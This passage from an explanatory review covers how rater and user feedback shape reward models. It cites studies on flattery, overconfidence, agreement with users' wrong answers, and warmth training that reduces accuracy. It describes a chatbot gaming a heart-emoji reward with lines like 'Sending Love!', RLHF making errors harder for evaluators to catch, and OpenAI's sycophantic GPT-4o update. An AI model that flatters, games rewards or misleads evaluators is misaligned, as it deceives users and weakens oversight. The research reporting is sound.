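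The 39.4 per cent figure also includes some human noise. When people are evenly divided, the majority view among three of them depends partly on chance, so even a perfect model of their preferences would often disagree with it. This applies particularly to flattery, because people chose the flattering version only about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often, but disagreed with the majority on roughly 40 per cent of individual pairs.

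The general-purpose models chose the flattering version 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Developers who replace human raters with model judges to avoid human weaknesses could therefore reward flattery more. But the people in this study judged one-off answers to someone else's opinions, which probably made flattery easier for them to resist.

Fein and colleagues tested a more harmful kind of agreement. They used only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a suggestion from the user that a wrong answer was right. The five models favoured the user's wrong answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Failure to identify the correct answer cannot explain this, because the models had scored it highest before the suggestion was added. In the worked example, by contrast, most raters would have chosen correctly if they had noticed the error.

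### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections for overconfidence. In the first, they trained the reward model further on copies of answers with high and low confidence ratings. For answers that had won their original comparison, the copy with the high rating should score higher, and for answers that had lost, the copy with the low rating should. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer, and compares this score with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

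score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence expressed between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if it states a confidence of 0.9, while an answer one point below average loses 0.8 for the same statement. The model therefore benefits from sounding sure only when its answer is good.

Both corrections made the trained models' stated confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Compared with ordinary training, the first reduced Llama 3's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

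Both corrections save work because nobody has to check which answers are true. But they depend on raters' choices, or on scores learned from those choices, to identify good answers. If most raters have missed an error, as in the worked example, the correction will reward the model for stating the wrong answer more confidently. It can remove a preference for confidence itself, but not the mistakes that confidence has already caused in the ratings.

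Fein and colleagues edited the list of numbers that a reward model uses to represent each answer before scoring it. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that roughly corresponds to hedging, and they removed each answer's component along it before computing the score. Afterwards, each model preferred the direct version when it ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it did not. Average accuracy on a broader test stayed at 70.1 per cent.

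Correcting stated confidence took more care. At full strength, the same method raised the correlation between the confidence level that one reward model favoured and whether its answer was correct from 0.18 to 0.39. In another model, where high confidence had been a useful signal, it lowered this correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. A weaker correction did not lower the correlation in that model. A developer would have to tune the correction for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

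The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the agreement raters reward is deserved, which could explain the failure. Agreement is then a useful sign of quality for a reward model trained on such choices, and undeserved agreement looks much like deserved agreement.

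*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added training examples in which an exaggerated answer loses. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The model had already favoured flattery slightly less than people did, so the extra training pushed it further from their choices. If people's liking for flattery is itself a distortion, a reward model that agrees with them less could be better, but a comparison with human verdicts cannot show this.

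Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent training from making the model more sycophantic. The calculation is exact, but applying the penalty requires some way to recognise agreement, and limiting it to agreement with false claims requires knowing which of the users' claims are false.

### When one correction moves the problem elsewhere

Correcting one bias can make another worse, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a small Llama model with a current reward model and penalised long answers, a common correction because reward models have often favoured length. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions it had to answer in its own words fell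 from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the correction harmless.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift in training pressure from one feature to another. When longer answers no longer earn more reward, training favors other features that do, and the length penalty also discourages hedges because they add words. The rise in confidence fits this account, but the much larger fall in accuracy could have a simpler cause, since a model penalized for length may leave out reasoning it needs to reach the right answer. Either way, the penalty caused both changes, because models trained without it kept their original confidence and accuracy.

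Flattery and length may be linked in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict online. Other users had judged these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. Telling people they are right takes less explanation, so a penalty on length could reward models for doing so. In the training experiment, though, sycophancy did not change significantly.

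Standard tests of reward models can easily miss such shifts because they use a fixed set of answers, while a trained model writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or went too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They also reviewed 30 published works on corrections, none of which reported enough evidence to establish success. Twelve found improvements in the answers that models produced under the corrected reward but did not check a full set of other features that might have changed.

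They recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward, at least briefly, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in its answers. Anyone trying to remove the effect of human-like tone from a reward should probably do the same. If raters dislike claims of friendship but like being agreed with, as the preference data suggest, a model penalised for claiming friendship could get its reward by agreeing with users instead.

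### Confidence after training

RLHF seems to have made some models overconfident. Leng and colleagues tested two models before and after preference training, asking each to answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence. The ratings were spread widely before the training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. One model learned through a reward model and the other through direct preference optimisation, so a quirk of either method is less likely to be responsible. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF can also make a model's mistakes harder for human evaluators to catch.

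Overconfidence is not inevitable. Lamparth and colleagues' models showed no increase in stated confidence when trained without the length penalty, although their reward model was one of the five that penalised hedging. They started with a model already trained to follow instructions, whose average confidence was 0.80, so earlier training may have produced most of the increase. The reward model's penalty for hedging may also have little effect on the number a model gives when asked how sure it is.

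Commercial models also vary. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, examined five of them and found calibration errors of up to 44 per cent. In some cases, words such as "certainly" and "maybe" matched the accuracy of the answers perfectly, while in others the more confident words went with less accurate answers. The models' use of these words depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. Since the companies do not publish their preference data, outsiders cannot tell how much of this comes from raters.

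### Warmth without raters

The best evidence on how warmth affects a trained model comes from an experiment that used neither raters' choices nor a reward model in training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They instructed it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

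The warm models made more mistakes. On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average. The original models had been wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) The difference varied with what the user said:

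| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so this training did not consistently make them less accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Instructing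 models to be warm, without fine-tuning, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so the rewriting could still have introduced some errors or unwarranted agreement. But the pattern suggests that the models learned more than a style. When people are being kind, they often avoid contradicting the other person, especially if that person is sad. A model trained on such conversations may learn to do both.

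If so, raters could make a model less accurate without ever preferring a wrong answer. In the worked example, a charming answer does harm only when raters miss the error. Here, preferring the warmer of two equally correct answers might be enough, because training the model to be warmer would make it agree more with users on questions the raters never saw. RLHF could counteract this if raters also penalised errors, which the warmth fine-tuning did not do directly. Ibrahim and colleagues mention raters who reward warmth over correctness only as one possible reason why the two conflict, and their experiment doesn't test it.

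The result is also a little hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' training test, in which ordinary preference data made a model sound less human. If typical comparisons do not push models towards a human-like tone, the danger comes more from developers who deliberately make models warm, for example to build a companion. However, warmth and human-like tone are different qualities, and one can increase without the other.

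### Hearts and thumbs

Feedback from users is more likely than paid ratings to make models emotional. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users can attach to messages from the company's chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Hearts are most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bond with the AI, and users often leave one when saying goodbye. The researchers combined this "love" reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, trained Llama models with different weights on love, and tested them on real users.

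A small weight on the love reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a larger one raised it by 28 per cent. The most visible change was in the model's tone, which became "more positive and bubbly". Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores fell under both weights. When the researchers optimised the model too strongly for the love reward, it began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without improving the answers.

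The two judgements were collected in very different ways, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that raters dislike claims of feeling from a machine. A rater who finds "Sending Love!" false or irritating can choose the other answer, while a user who finds it irritating leaves no heart, like nearly everyone else. The love reward therefore mostly reflects the taste of the few people who respond to affection by leaving a heart.

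Users also give a heart to a single message rather than choosing between two, so their goodwill towards the chatbot can affect the data. In a comparison, that goodwill would apply to both answers and cancel out. People who are fond of the chatbot presumably leave more hearts, and the reward model will then score the kinds of answers that appear in their conversations somewhat higher. If seeing a mind in a model makes people fonder of it, the effect should show up in data like this. Han and colleagues did not ask users what they believed about the chatbot, so this is untested.

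OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

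The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not report a test that separated the effects of these changes. Its account therefore supports the view that the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but does not show how much.

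OpenAI does not say whether paid raters supplied the primary signal. If they did, the episode would fit the pattern in the preference data, where people seemed to favour flattery more the closer they were to being the person flattered. Neither account says whether users thought the model understood them or had feelings.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The automated tests gave good results but included no specific check for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the update.
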